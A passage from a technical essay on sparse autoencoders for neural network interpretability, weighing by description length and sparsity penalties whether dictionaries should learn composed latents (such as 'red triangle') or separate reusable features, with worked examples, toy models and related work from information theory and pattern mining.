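Using eight separate latents also depends on directions adding. If the network had an unrelated direction for each of the 15 combinations, eight latents could not reconstruct the activations. Even when directions add, the sum can fail to show which colour goes with which shape, though only if an image has more than one object. An image with a red triangle and a blue circle would produce $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$, and so would an image with a blue triangle and a red circle. Composed latents don't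 help, because "red triangle" plus "blue circle" is the same vector as "blue triangle" plus "red circle". A network that can tell these images apart must represent more than the sum. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful directions may miss such binding mechanisms. Its example is the "ID" vector, which encodes information by reference and may have no meaning of its own.

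The remaining assumption is that combinations outnumber parts. Five colours and three shapes give 15 combinations and eight parts, but two colours and two shapes give four of each. With $k$ factors of $n$ values each, there are $n^k$ combinations and $kn$ parts.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn this difference into a general definition. They consider the shortest program that outputs a set of vectors $Z$, and assume that it has a particular form. It contains a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector and a "semantics" function that converts sentences into vectors. In a sparse autoencoder, the list of active latents corresponds to the sentence and the decoder to the semantics. If the vectors for sentences of $M$ words from a vocabulary of $V$ words have nothing to do with each other, the function can only be a lookup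 table with $V^M$ entries. If each word contributes its own piece of the vector, $V$ entries are enough. The compositionality of $Z$ is the ratio

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

where $K(Z)$ is the length of the shortest program and $K(Z \mid W)$ is the length that remains if someone supplies the sentences $W$ for free. A rich set of vectors with simple semantics has a high ratio. In synthetic data with known programs, the ratio rose as sentences became longer. It fell when the lookup table assigned vectors to groups of words instead of single words.

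### The bits that name the pair

Suppose first that every feature has strength 1 when present, so the sender only has to say which latents are active. Each state of one dictionary corresponds to exactly one state of the other, so joint coding takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits for both. Separate coding gives different totals:

$$15\,H(\tfrac{1}{15}) \approx 5.30 \qquad\qquad 5\,H(\tfrac15) + 3\,H(\tfrac13) \approx 3.61 + 2.75 = 6.36$$

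The 15 composed latents take about one bit less to code than the eight separate colour and shape latents, even though colour and shape are independent. This is because the colour latents depend on each other. Exactly one of them is active on every image, so coding each one separately wastes 1.29 bits. Coding the shape latents separately wastes another 1.17 bits for the same reason. Exactly one composed latent is also active on every image, but the composed latents form a single group, and coding them separately wastes 1.39 bits in total.

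Some of this waste is easy to avoid. If four colour latents are silent, the image must have the fifth colour, so the fifth latent is redundant. The decoder's constant offset $b_d$ can stand in for it. Let the offset be $v_{\text{white}} + v_{\text{circle}}$, and let the "red" latent add $v_{\text{red}} - v_{\text{white}}$. Six latents now suffice, and separate coding takes $4H(\tfrac15) + 2H(\tfrac13) \approx 4.72$ bits. The same trick makes the "white circle" latent unnecessary in the other dictionary, which then takes $14\,H(\tfrac{1}{15}) \approx 4.95$ bits. The parts are now shorter by 0.22 bits, so the order under separate coding depends on whether the offset represents a default image. (The shorter code is harder to read, though, since a latent that adds red and subtracts white is no longer simply "red".)

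In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (1989), the neuroscientists Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison looked for reversible recodings of a message that minimise this sum of separate entropies. A smaller sum means the symbols are closer to independent. The three tried this on keyboard characters, repeatedly recoding pairs, triples and longer groups of an original 7-bit code. They also proved that a larger output channel can lower the sum. The move from eight latents to 15 does this, lowering the sum from 6.36 bits to 5.30.

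Minimizing this sum does not by itself produce readable parts. If the sender numbers the 15 combinations from 1 to 15 in binary, the entropies of the four digits add up to only 3.99 bits, less than any of the dictionaries above. But "the second digit is 1" picks out an arbitrary set of coloured shapes. A sparse autoencoder can't use this code because its decoder only adds directions, and it takes at least six directions to build all 15 activations from a fixed offset. The argument for reusable parts therefore depends largely on the assumption that directions add.

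Barlow wanted independent elements mainly because they help with learning. In *Unsupervised Learning*, Barlow (1989) argues that they allow a learner to learn associations with logical functions of the elements, such as "red and triangle", as well as with the elements themselves. If the elements are independent, the frequencies of red and of triangles give the expected frequency of red triangles, so the learner can recognize an unusual coincidence without storing every combination. Reusable parts have this advantage even when they save no bits. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) later concluded that the original hypothesis had put too much emphasis on compressive coding and on saving neurons.

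### The dictionary cost and the amount of data

The upper bound that Ayonrinde and colleagues use includes bits for amplitudes as well as names. At 7 bits per amplitude, a composed latent takes $7 + \log_2 15 \approx 10.9$ bits per image, and the two parts take $2 \times (7 + \log_2 8) = 20$. The second amplitude accounts for 7 of the 9.1 extra bits. The other 2.1 arise because naming two latents out of eight, one after the other, takes more bits than naming one out of 15.

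The dictionary cost goes the other way. Suppose that the activations have 768 numbers, as in GPT-2, and that each number in a direction also takes 7 bits. A direction then takes 5,376 bits, and the composed dictionary has seven more of them:

| | 15 composed latents | 8 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint coding, fixed strengths | 3.91 bits per image | 3.91 bits per image |
| Separate coding, fixed strengths | 5.30 | 6.36 |
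| Separate coding, with a default image in the offset | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| Upper bound with 7-bit amplitudes | 10.9 | 20 |
| Dictionary, sent once | 80,640 bits | 43,008 bits |

(The dictionary costs in the last row are for the full 15 and eight latents.)

By the upper bound, the composed latents save 9.1 bits per image, so they offset their extra 37,632 bits after about 4,100 images. The compositional code has the shorter total description only for datasets smaller than that. Fel and colleagues' rule, under which a direction's precision depends on the amount of data, puts the break-even point at about 3,500 images. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens that Leask and colleagues used. Over that many tokens, seven extra directions add about a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

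More factors move the break-even point a long way. With six factors of ten values each, there are 60 parts and a million combinations. The upper bound is 77.4 bits per input for the parts and 26.9 for a single composed latent. The larger dictionary takes 5.4 billion more bits, which the composed latents make up after about $10^8$ inputs, when each combination has occurred roughly 100 times. In general, a composed latent for $k$ factors of $n$ values saves

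$$k\,(B + \log_2 kn) - (B + k\log_2 n) = (k-1)\,B + k\log_2 k$$

bits per input, where $B$ is the number of bits per amplitude. This saving grows only slightly faster than the number of factors, whereas the number of combinations grows exponentially. With eight factors of ten values, the break-even point is already at about 7 billion inputs.

So the dictionary's description length favours reusable parts when there are many factors, but it becomes negligible with enough data for any fixed number of factors. Ayonrinde and colleagues rely on this when they leave out the dictionary's length, but that also removes the most obvious reason to prefer eight latents to 15.

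The ratio of Elmoznino and colleagues behaves differently because its denominator excludes the bits for the sentences, the part that grows with the data here. For a million images with fixed strengths and no reconstruction error, the ratio is about 92 if eight directions generate all the activations, and about 49 if the combinations have 15 unrelated directions. More data raises both numbers, but the first stays nearly twice the second. However, this comparison is between two different networks, and the ratio doesn't determine which of two dictionaries to choose for one network whose directions add. If the sender had to correct an error on every input, the bits for those corrections would also outgrow the bits for the decoder.

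### One strength or two

Whether the 7 bits for the second amplitude are a real saving depends on how the strengths of colour and shape vary.

If every strength is 1, the amplitudes take no bits to send. With joint coding, separate colour and shape latents then need as many bits to encode the data as one latent per combination. Their dictionary takes fewer bits, so their total description is shorter however much data there is.

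If the strengths of the colour and shape vary together and are always equal, the second amplitude repeats the first. Coding the two amplitudes separately sends the same number twice, so the composed latents save 7 bits. Coding them jointly removes the repetition, and the two codes again differ only in dictionary cost.

A composed latent has only one amplitude, so it cannot record both the colour's strength and the shape's strength when they vary independently. Let the colour have strength $a$ and the shape strength $b$, both with variance $\sigma^2$. The "red triangle" latent points along the diagonal between $v_{\text{red}}$ and $v_{\text{triangle}}$. Its best amplitude is $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, which leaves an error of length $|a-b|/\sqrt2$ perpendicular to the diagonal. The average squared error is $\sigma^2$, as large as the variance of the latent's amplitude.

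To reach the same accuracy as the parts, the sender must also transmit the error. If the code for the error can depend on which latent is active, a single number is enough, because the receiver can infer the error's direction from the latent. That number takes as many bits as the missing amplitude, so the saving disappears. The rule of Fel and colleagues encodes the error without regard to which latent is active. The errors of the 15 combinations together span seven dimensions, so encoding the error to the accuracy of a 7-bit amplitude takes about 39 bits. The composed latents then need about 50 bits per image, compared with 20 for the parts. Unlike the description length of the dictionary, this difference recurs on every image, so more data doesn't reduce it.

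But the tolerance has to be tight enough for the difference between the strengths to matter. By the same calculation, the composed latents are still shorter when an amplitude takes less than about 2 bits. Most of their error is then too small to matter to the receiver.

A wide dictionary could also have many versions of "red triangle", each with a different proportion of red to triangle. Matching the accuracy of a 7-bit amplitude takes on the order of 128 versions of each of the 15 combinations. Coding one version and its amplitude then takes $7 + \log_2(15 \times 128) \approx 17.9$ bits. Coding the two parts jointly with their amplitudes also takes $3.9 + 14 = 17.9$ bits, because the 7 bits saved on the second amplitude are spent on specifying the version. The dictionary also needs 1,920 directions instead of eight.

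Hinton and Zemel (1994) showed in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* that reusable parts can add accuracy. They trained autoencoders to minimize the total bits for the code and the error. In their "factorial vector quantization", the hidden units form several pools with exactly one active unit in each, and the outputs of the active units add up to the reconstruction. The coloured shapes would need one pool of five units and one of three.

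The data were 200 images of 8 by 12 pixels, each showing a smooth curve through five points at random heights. A network with four pools of six units learned to use each pool to represent the height of one segment of the curve. On new images it needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the error, or 25 in total. A network with all 24 units in a single pool, where each unit has to stand for a whole curve, needed only 4 bits for the code but 36 for the error, or 40 in total. A linear network with 24 units had a slightly lower error but a much longer code.

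Hinton and Zemel leave out the dictionary's description length on the grounds that data are plentiful, and the two networks have the same number of units, so the 15 bits come entirely from accuracy. Four pools of six units can form 1,296 different codes. A single pool would need 1,296 units to form as many, which is more than six times the number of training images. The network chooses the active unit in each pool independently, and any dependence between the pools adds bits to the message. Minimizing the message length during training therefore pushes the pools towards describing independent things.

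### Composed latents in a two-by-two toy model

Standard sparse autoencoders minimize an L1 penalty instead of the number of bits. Anders and colleagues used the smallest possible case to test whether such autoencoders find the individual features or their combinations. The data have two pairs of features, which we can think of as red or blue and circle or triangle. Each input has one feature from each pair, and all four combinations are equally likely. A tiny network compresses the four input numbers into two hidden ones, then reconstructs the original four. It learns to represent red and blue as opposite directions along one axis, and circle and triangle as opposite directions along another.

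The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the two hidden numbers. When the two strengths were always equal, the latents mostly pointed along the diagonals, so they represented combinations. Only one of the five autoencoders shown for this case found any true feature. The researchers consider this partly reasonable, because pairs may be the most natural way to describe data that contain only fixed pairs.

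They were more surprised by the result for independent strengths. The calculation above suggests that composed latents should do badly in that case, yet the autoencoders found the four combinations even more consistently. Some runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found single features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with composed latents.

This happens because the toy model has only two dimensions, so four latents along the diagonals can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. For an input with red at strength 0.9 and triangle at 0.6, the "red triangle" latent fires at 1.06, which adds 0.75 of each. The "red circle" latent then fires at 0.21 even though no circle is present. It adds the missing 0.15 of red and, because circle is the opposite of triangle, removes the extra 0.15 of triangle. The amplitudes add up to 1.27, compared with 1.5 for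 the true features. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the true features.

Description length would favour the true features by a small margin, whereas the L1 penalty favours the combinations. Both codes have four latents, two of them active on each input, so they need the same number of bits for the dictionary and for identifying the active latents. The strengths of the true features are independent, but the amplitudes along the diagonals are not, since they can't both be large. At high accuracy, coding each amplitude separately therefore takes about 0.44 bits more per input for the diagonals than for the true features.

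Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of the inputs had only one feature. Each feature then occurred alone on 18.75% of inputs, and each combination on 6.25%. More autoencoders found the true features, but no learning rate or penalty strength worked consistently. They attribute composed latents in general to the L1 penalty, but that explanation is doubtful for this dataset. An input with one feature activates two diagonal latents, so its penalty is 1.41 times as high as with the true features. By the same arithmetic as before, the average penalty is 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonal latents. The true features have the lower penalty once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. If that is right, the failures at 75% probably occur because training settles on a poor solution.

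The paper stresses that two sets of two features are a special case, because there are as many combinations as features. With $n$ features in each set, there are $n^2$ combinations, each rarer than the individual features. The paper predicts that autoencoders will recover the true features when $n$ is large, but leaves this case for later work.

### When separate latents are stable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that a dictionary must satisfy to be a local minimum of the usual training loss, squared error plus an L1 penalty. The analysis assumes that each input gets the best possible amplitudes, so it ignores the limits of a real encoder.

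For two latents, the main condition concerns what one does while the other is silent. Let $z_2$ be the amplitude of the second latent, and define

$$u_2 = \frac{z_2}{\text{mean}(z_2)} - 1$$

which is $-1$ when the latent is silent and averages zero over the data. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and the largest value that $u_2$ takes on inputs where the first latent is silent. For perpendicular directions $-\cos\theta$ is zero, so the second latent must sometimes be above its average and sometimes below it while the first is silent. In a larger dictionary, the condition applies to all the other latents at once. Their values of $-\cos\theta$, taken as a list, must be a weighted average of the lists of $u$ values on inputs where the given latent is silent.

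Independent features pass easily. Correlated features can also stay separate if, when any one feature is absent, the others can still take their full range of values. Dorrell also considers data in which each feature occurs alone on at least one input and at least one input has no features. If these features have perpendicular directions and fixed strengths, separate latents for them pass when, whichever latent is left out, the firing rates of the rest add up to at most 1.

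Latents for mutually exclusive categories, such as colours, pass the test with perpendicular directions as long as some inputs belong to no category. If about half the inputs belong to no category, the latents pass whatever the angles between their directions. But perpendicular latents fail when every input belongs to a category, and every image in the example has a colour, so the eight-latent code is not a stable optimum. The offset can replace one latent in each group, which makes that latent redundant, like the fifth colour earlier. The eight latents would pass if some images had no colour and some had no shape, independently of each other.

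Dorrell tested the condition by training two-latent dictionaries on small datasets, and the latents mixed the features only where the condition predicted they would. In a published GPT-2 dictionary, none of the 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 most active latents violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Trained dictionaries evidently satisfy the condition, but this doesn't show that their latents are reusable parts. In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, the true features and the diagonals both satisfy it, so it can't predict which of them training will find.

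The condition rules out only small improvements. A wide enough dictionary allows a large one, because a composed latent lowers the L1 penalty wherever it replaces two others. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, the loss is lowest when every ray of data (a half-line starting at the offset) has its own latent. With fixed strengths, the coloured shapes are 15 points, so the dictionary needs at most 15 latents, one per combination. With independent strengths, there can be as many rays as images, and the dictionary that is best for sparsity is then a lookup table with one latent per image.

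## When a frequent conjunction earns its own latent

Every image in the last example had exactly one colour and one shape, but most features are less regular. An image can contain something red, a triangle, both or neither. A dictionary can have a latent for the conjunction of red and triangle as well as a latent for each alone. Whether the extra latent is worth having depends on how often red and triangle occur together, how often they would do so by chance, and whether one number can describe the strength of both.

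### Common pairs against rare features

Suppose a dictionary has room for only three latents, and the network represents three features: red, triangle and stripes. Stripes are much rarer than the other two, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The obvious dictionary has one latent per feature. Another has one latent for red alone, one for triangle alone and one for both together, with none for stripes. The second dictionary needs one fewer active latent on every red triangle, but it leaves an error on every striped image.

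Which dictionary has the lower training loss depends on the frequencies and on the coefficient $\lambda$ of the L1 penalty. If every amplitude takes its best value, the composed latent lowers the loss on each red triangle by

$$(2-\sqrt2)\,\lambda - \tfrac14\lambda^2$$

and the lack of a "stripes" latent raises it on each striped image by $(1-\lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the dictionary without stripes is better as soon as red triangles are 2.4 times as common as stripes. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they have to be 16 times as common. A weaker penalty therefore protects rare features, but it also lets more latents fire on each input. A wider dictionary has room for stripes, but if the strengths of red and triangle vary, further "red triangle" latents with other proportions compete for that room.

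An ordinary encoder can produce the three latents that never fire together. Let $r$ and $t$ be the strengths of red and triangle. The latents

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r-t), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t-r), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(r+t-1)$$

fire on red alone, triangle alone and both, respectively, as long as the strengths are 0 or 1. But a red patch of strength 2 with no triangle makes the third latent fire as well. If both features range between the same lowest and highest strength, no choice of weights prevents such false alarms unless the highest is less than twice the lowest. The clean three-latent code therefore suits features that are nearly on-off.

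### The boundary in bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues use on-off features in their toy model of this choice, and count bits instead of active latents. If red has probability $p_R$, triangle $p_T$ and the two together $p_{RT}$, separate coding takes

$$H(p_R) + H(p_T)$$

bits for two latents and

$$H(p_R - p_{RT}) + H(p_T - p_{RT}) + H(p_{RT})$$

for three. Although the three-latent code has the lower L0, it doesn't always take fewer bits. For features of equal frequency, the paper finds that two latents are cheaper when the correlation between the features is low and three are cheaper when it is high.

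Let red and triangle each occur in 10% of images:

| Red triangles | Correlation | L0 with three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | Bits for either code, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of images (chance) | 0 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 2.46% | 0.16 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.150 | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

L0 with two latents is 0.2 in every row. The preference flips at a correlation of about 0.16, when red triangles are about two and a half times as common as they would be by chance.

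At chance frequency, the third latent saves bits on red triangles but loses more on the other images. On a red triangle, one firing of a latent with probability 0.01 takes about 8.1 bits (including its share of the bits for all the times it is inactive), whereas "red" and "triangle" take 4.7 bits each. On the other images, the latents for red alone and triangle alone fire less often than "red" and "triangle" did, so each firing takes 4.85 bits instead of 4.69. There are 18 such firings for every red triangle, so the net loss is about 1.6 bits per red triangle.

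The boundary depends strongly on how common the features are:

| Each feature occurs in | Together by chance | Boundary | Boundary relative to chance | Correlation at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 25% | 38% | 1.5 times | 0.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 times | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.027% | 2.7 times | 0.017 |

For rare features, the boundary approaches $e\,p_R\,p_T$, which is 2.72 times the chance frequency. Latents in language models usually fire rarely. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the average latent fires on 0.26% of tokens. At that frequency, a correlation of about 0.0045 is enough to favour giving the conjunction its own latent. A word and its topic will often be more strongly correlated than that.

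Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that minimizing description length can limit this code, which they call undesirable splitting. It does so for common features, but for rare ones it rules out the third latent only when the two occur together little more often than by chance. The penalty for the third latent is also small, at most about 0.016 bits per image when each feature appears in 10% of images.

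### One amplitude instead of two

The toy model has no amplitudes. If each active latent also takes 7 bits for its amplitude, the third latent saves 7 bits on every red triangle, as long as one number can describe both strengths. With independent features at 10%, this saves 0.07 bits per image, more than the 0.016 bits lost in naming the latents. The third latent now shortens the description even at zero correlation, and it would still do so if red and triangle occurred together up to 38 times less often than by chance.

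So the parts are cheaper in the toy model mainly because amplitudes are free there. However, as with the coloured shapes, the 7 bits depend on how the two strengths vary. Suppose that they have correlation $c$ across red triangles, and that the sender must reproduce both to the accuracy of a 7-bit amplitude. Two separate amplitudes take 14 bits. By the same bell-curve formula that Fel and colleagues use, the amplitude of "red triangle" and the leftover difference together take

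$$14 + \tfrac12\log_2(1-c^2)$$

bits. Even with $c = 0.9$, the composed latent saves only 1.2 bits on the amplitudes. To make up the 1.6 bits lost in naming, $c$ has to be above about 0.94. (This assumes that the sender codes the leftover difference along a direction the receiver already knows.)

The remaining cost is the direction of the new latent. For rare features whose strengths keep a fixed ratio, the conjunction shortens the whole message roughly when

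$$n\,(B + \log_2 r - 1.44) > C$$

Here $n$ is the number of red triangles in the data, $B$ is the bits per amplitude, $r$ is the pair's frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance, and $C$ is the bits needed to describe the direction. Fel and colleagues' formula gives a $C$ of about 10,800 bits for GPT-2 and 300 million tokens. With $B = 7$ and $r = 1$, a conjunction has to occur about 1,900 times to earn its own latent. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens occur together 30,000 times, which is more than enough. If each fires on 0.1% of tokens, they occur together only 300 times, and their conjunction doesn't earn a latent unless it occurs nearly five times as often as expected by chance.

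This threshold assumes that the sender describes "red triangle" from scratch. If the sender instead writes "the sum of latents 812 and 20,344", the direction takes about 29 bits in a dictionary of 25,000 latents, and six occurrences are enough to justify a separate latent. The number of conjunctions in the shortest description depends heavily on how the sender is allowed to describe them.

### Counting active latents instead of bits

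Mencattini and colleagues get a much more general result in favour of mixed latents, but they measure the rate by L0. Alongside L0 and reconstruction error, they consider a third quantity, polysemanticity, which is the extent to which latents mix several concepts. A latent's score is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and that of the nearest true concept, and the dictionary's score is the average over its latents. A latent for red alone scores 0, and an equal mixture of red and triangle scores 0.5.

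Let $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ be the lowest L0 of any autoencoder with error at most $D_0$ and polysemanticity at most $P_0$. They prove that lowering $P_0$ can never lower $R^*$. Similarly, for a fixed L0, requiring purer latents can never lower the best achievable error. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter limit on polysemanticity can only remove autoencoders from consideration, and the minimum over a subset can't be lower than the minimum over the full set.

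For the same reason, we can learn little about interpretability from the theorem. It would hold for any other restriction on the latents, such as a rule that their directions must have a positive first coordinate, and it would hold with bits in place of L0. It also allows purity to leave L0 unchanged, as the paper acknowledges, although one of its summaries says that purer latents are "never a free lunch". The important question is when purity increases L0.

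To answer this, the authors add assumptions. The concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, each is either on or off, the autoencoder has no offsets, and each latent reads and writes a plain sum of concepts with weights of 0 or 1. A dictionary of pure latents that reports only concepts actually present then satisfies

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of concepts present}]$$

In a pure dictionary, each active latent removes one unit of error, so if red and triangle each appear in 10% of inputs, L0 and error sum to 0.2. Keeping both latents gives an L0 of 0.2 and no error, and dropping "triangle" gives an L0 of 0.1 and an error of 0.1. When red and triangle co-occur at chance, the three-latent code has an L0 of 0.19 and no error, which no pure dictionary can achieve, because the single latent "red triangle" removes two units of error.

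The paper then works through the smallest case in which the dictionary is also too narrow, with three concepts and two latents. Take triangle and stripes as the concepts that the best pure dictionary represents, so that red, which it leaves out, is no more common than either. Replacing "triangle" with "red triangle" lowers the error when

$$p_{RT} + p_{RTS} > p_T + p_{TS}$$

The subscripts list exactly which of red, triangle and stripes are present. The left side is the frequency of triangles that are red, and the right side that of triangles that are not. A merged latent is therefore better when more than half of all triangles are red. This kind of merging in a dictionary that is too narrow is known as feature hedging. (The inequality is for dictionaries in which both latents may fire on the same input.)

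Mencattini and colleagues stress that whether merging features helps depends on how often they occur together, not on their correlation. For example, if red, triangle and stripes each occur independently in 60% of images, then 60% of triangles are red, so merging red and triangle into one latent helps even though their correlation is zero. If each occurs in 10% of images and red triangles occur in 4%, the correlation is 0.33, but only 40% of triangles are red, so merging hurts.

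Another code in the paper has one latent for "red triangle" and one for triangles that aren't red, which the authors call feature splitting. When both latents may fire, it has a lower error than the best pure dictionary if

$$p_{RT} > p_S + p_{RS} + p_{TS}$$

Adding $p_{RTS}$ to both sides gives the condition that red triangles are more common than stripes. This can't be true, because stripes are at least as common as red. The other inequality of this type for two active latents is impossible for the same reason. Splitting becomes worthwhile only when at most one latent may fire on each input. A latent for striped triangles and one for plain triangles then do better than "triangle" and "stripes" if more than half of all striped images contain a triangle. The paper argues that the same mechanism causes both hedging and splitting in narrow dictionaries. But its inequalities suggest that hedging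 needs only a shortage of latents, whereas splitting also needs a limit on how many may fire.

The emphasis on joint occurrence depends on measuring the rate by L0, which counts every active latent equally. Measured in bits, a rare latent takes more to name each time it fires. Suppose red and triangle each occur in half of all images, independently, so that 25% of images show red triangles. Naming the active latents then takes 0.43 bits more per image with a third latent for red triangles than with two latents. But if each feature occurs in 1% of images, red triangles need to make up only 0.03% before the third latent saves bits. A separate latent can therefore save bits for a pair about 800 times rarer than one for which it adds them. The saving on names depends on how far the pair's frequency exceeds chance, while the saving from a shared amplitude grows with joint occurrence alone. The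 paper's model lacks this second saving because its concepts are on-off and have no amplitudes to share.

Their experiment supports the general tendency even when some of the assumptions don't hold. They trained TopK autoencoders on data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the directions could not all be perpendicular, and about 0.6 concepts were active per sample. They varied the number of latents allowed to fire from one to eight and added a penalty on mixed latents. Purer dictionaries had a higher error at the same L0 or a higher L0 at the same error. They conclude that making latents purer without raising either quantity requires different training data, because neither a new architecture nor a better optimizer can remove the trade-off. But using a different rate can also change the optimum.

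### Item combinations that survive compression

Data mining offers evidence about methods that count all the bits and can choose any combination. Pattern mining looks for sets of items that often occur together, such as products in supermarket baskets. The number of frequent sets is usually enormous, and most of them describe the same baskets. *KRIMP* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2010) chooses among them by description length. Its algorithm, Krimp, builds a table of item sets, each with its own code, and replaces every basket with the codes of non-overlapping sets that make it up. A set used $u$ times out of $U$ has a code of $\log_2(U/u)$ bits. The total description length also includes the table, which spells out each set using the codes of its single items. "Red triangle" can likewise be described in few bits as a sum of known parts.

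A small example in the paper has eight baskets: five contain A, B and C, one contains A and B, one only A and one only B. Coding the items individually takes about 39 bits, including the table. Adding an entry for ABC reduces the total to 26 bits. Adding another entry for AB saves half a bit on the baskets but lengthens the table, so the total rises to 33 bits. AB occurs in six baskets, one more than ABC, but it isn't worth an entry because ABC already covers five of them. A conjunction's frequency in the data matters less than how often the code would use it once the other entries are in the table.

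Krimp starts from the single items and tries candidates one at a time, beginning with the most frequent. It keeps a candidate if it shortens the total length, then removes older entries that no longer help. A dataset of 8,124 mushroom descriptions built from 119 items yields about 5.6 billion candidate sets. Krimp keeps 442 of them, almost four times the number of single items, and the total length falls to 20.6% of what it is with single items alone. As an independent check, Vreeken and colleagues used the tables to classify new records, assigning each to the class whose table encoded it in the fewest bits. The average accuracy over 19 datasets was 84.5%, the same as for support vector machines, a standard classification method.

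To test whether the savings came from real dependence between items, they also shuffled three datasets, keeping each item's frequency and each record's length but removing the associations between items. All three became much harder to compress. On Nursery, for example, the compressed size rose from 45.5% to 77.5% of the size using only single items. The table also held more conjunctions, about 849 instead of 260, though they were shorter on average. So Krimp keeps conjunctions even when the items are close to independent.

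This is probably because Krimp sends a record's codes one after another, which wastes bits on their order. Merging two codes therefore saves bits even if their items are independent. For records with $\bar L$ codes each, merging two items that co-occur $r$ times as often as chance saves roughly $\log_2 \bar L + \log_2 r - 1.44$ bits per use, before counting the bits for the code table. Nursery has nine items per record, so merging independent items saves about 1.7 bits per use. If each latent's on-off state were coded separately, the same merge would lose 1.44 bits per use.

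The choice of code therefore affects how many conjunctions are kept. Vreeken and colleagues mention two related methods that also encode which items are absent. LESS selects only tens of sets but compresses less well than Krimp, while Pack compresses better and typically selects many more sets. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, Galbrun (2020) calls the freedom to design the encoding both a blessing and a curse. Researchers can give uninteresting patterns long codes, but they risk being accused of "putting your fingers on the scale". Anyone who applies the principle to autoencoders has the same freedom, because they can choose a code that uses 10,800 bits for the direction of "red triangle" or one that uses 29.

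Krimp also has an easier task than an autoencoder, because its items are either present or absent and it must reproduce the data exactly. Galbrun explains that pattern miners compare only lossless codes because a shorter message could otherwise reflect a worse reconstruction rather than better use of structure. An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, so a "red triangle" latent can shorten the description merely by discarding the difference between the strengths of "red" and "triangle".

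Even in this simpler setting, nobody can be certain of finding the shortest description, because there are far too many possible tables to search. Krimp instead considers candidates in a fixed order and never reconsiders those it has rejected. Smets and Vreeken, in *Slim*, report better compression with a different search, so Krimp's selections are not the best possible. On five datasets, Vreeken and colleagues removed every conjunction that Krimp had chosen and reran it on the remaining candidates, and the compressed size rose by at most 0.6 percentage points. Since a completely different set of conjunctions described the data almost as briefly, a short description is weak evidence that any particular conjunction in it is special.

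## Feature splitting: when a finer distinction pays for its bits

A "red triangle" latent gives the receiver no information that "red" and "triangle" together lack. But when a wide dictionary splits "red" into latents for particular shades, its list of active latents contains more information than the narrow dictionary's, so the argument that relabelling saves nothing doesn't apply. The split dictionary needs more bits to name its active latents, even under joint coding, but it may leave a smaller error. If the new latents all add nearly the same direction, they only duplicate the old one and the extra bits are wasted.

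### Ten latents in place of one

Suppose a "red" latent fires on 10% of images. Its on-off state takes $H(0.1) \approx 0.469$ bits per image. A wider dictionary has ten latents for ten equally common shades instead, and exactly one of them fires on each red image. Coding them separately takes

$$10\,H(0.01) \approx 0.808$$

bits per image, which is 0.339 more. Only one image in ten is red, so the split adds about 3.4 bits per firing. Joint coding hardly helps, because naming one of ten equally common shades takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits in any code.

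An uneven split adds fewer bits per firing than an even one. If nine tenths of the reds are plain and one tenth are crimson, replacing "red" with "plain red" and "crimson" adds only about 0.48 bits.

A split can recover some of these bits by narrowing the range of amplitudes, but that alone can never justify the split. If scarlet is always strong and crimson always faint, each shade's amplitude covers a narrower range and takes fewer bits. But knowing the shade can't save more bits on the amplitude than it takes to name the shade. With ten equal shades, it saves at most 3.32 bits, slightly less than the 3.39 that the split adds under separate coding.

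The remaining error can. Let each shade add its own direction of length $s$, perpendicular to "red" and to the other shades. A single "red" latent can add only the average of the ten, and the leftover varies along nine directions, with a variance of $0.01\,s^2$ in each across all images. Under the rule of Fel and colleagues, the sender transmits this leftover only if its variance exceeds the tolerance $\delta$. Once the variance is about 5% above $\delta$, transmitting it takes more than the 0.339 bits that the split adds. So under this rule the split pays almost as soon as the receiver needs the shades at all. (A cleverer sender could keep the "red" latent and describe the leftover by naming one of ten known vectors. That takes the same 3.3 bits, so the split would gain nothing.)

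A dictionary could also keep "red" and add ten latents for the shades alone. Under separate coding, the names then take $0.469 + 0.808 = 1.277$ bits per image, because the state of "red" repeats what the shade latents already imply. At 7 bits per amplitude, the second active latent adds an average of 0.7 bits per image. The split dictionary's code is shorter by 11.7 bits per red image, and it uses one fewer direction. Separate parts have an advantage only if they recur elsewhere. If the network used the same ten shade directions for red, green and blue, 13 directions would replace 30.

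Splitting one latent into ten also adds nine directions to the dictionary. At the earlier figure of 10,800 bits per direction for GPT-2, these take about 97,000 bits. That is 0.003 bits per firing if the original latent fires on 10% of the 300 million tokens, and 32 bits per firing if it fires on one token in 100,000. Fine splits are therefore easier to justify by description length for common latents than for rare ones.

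### A thousand latents for two clusters

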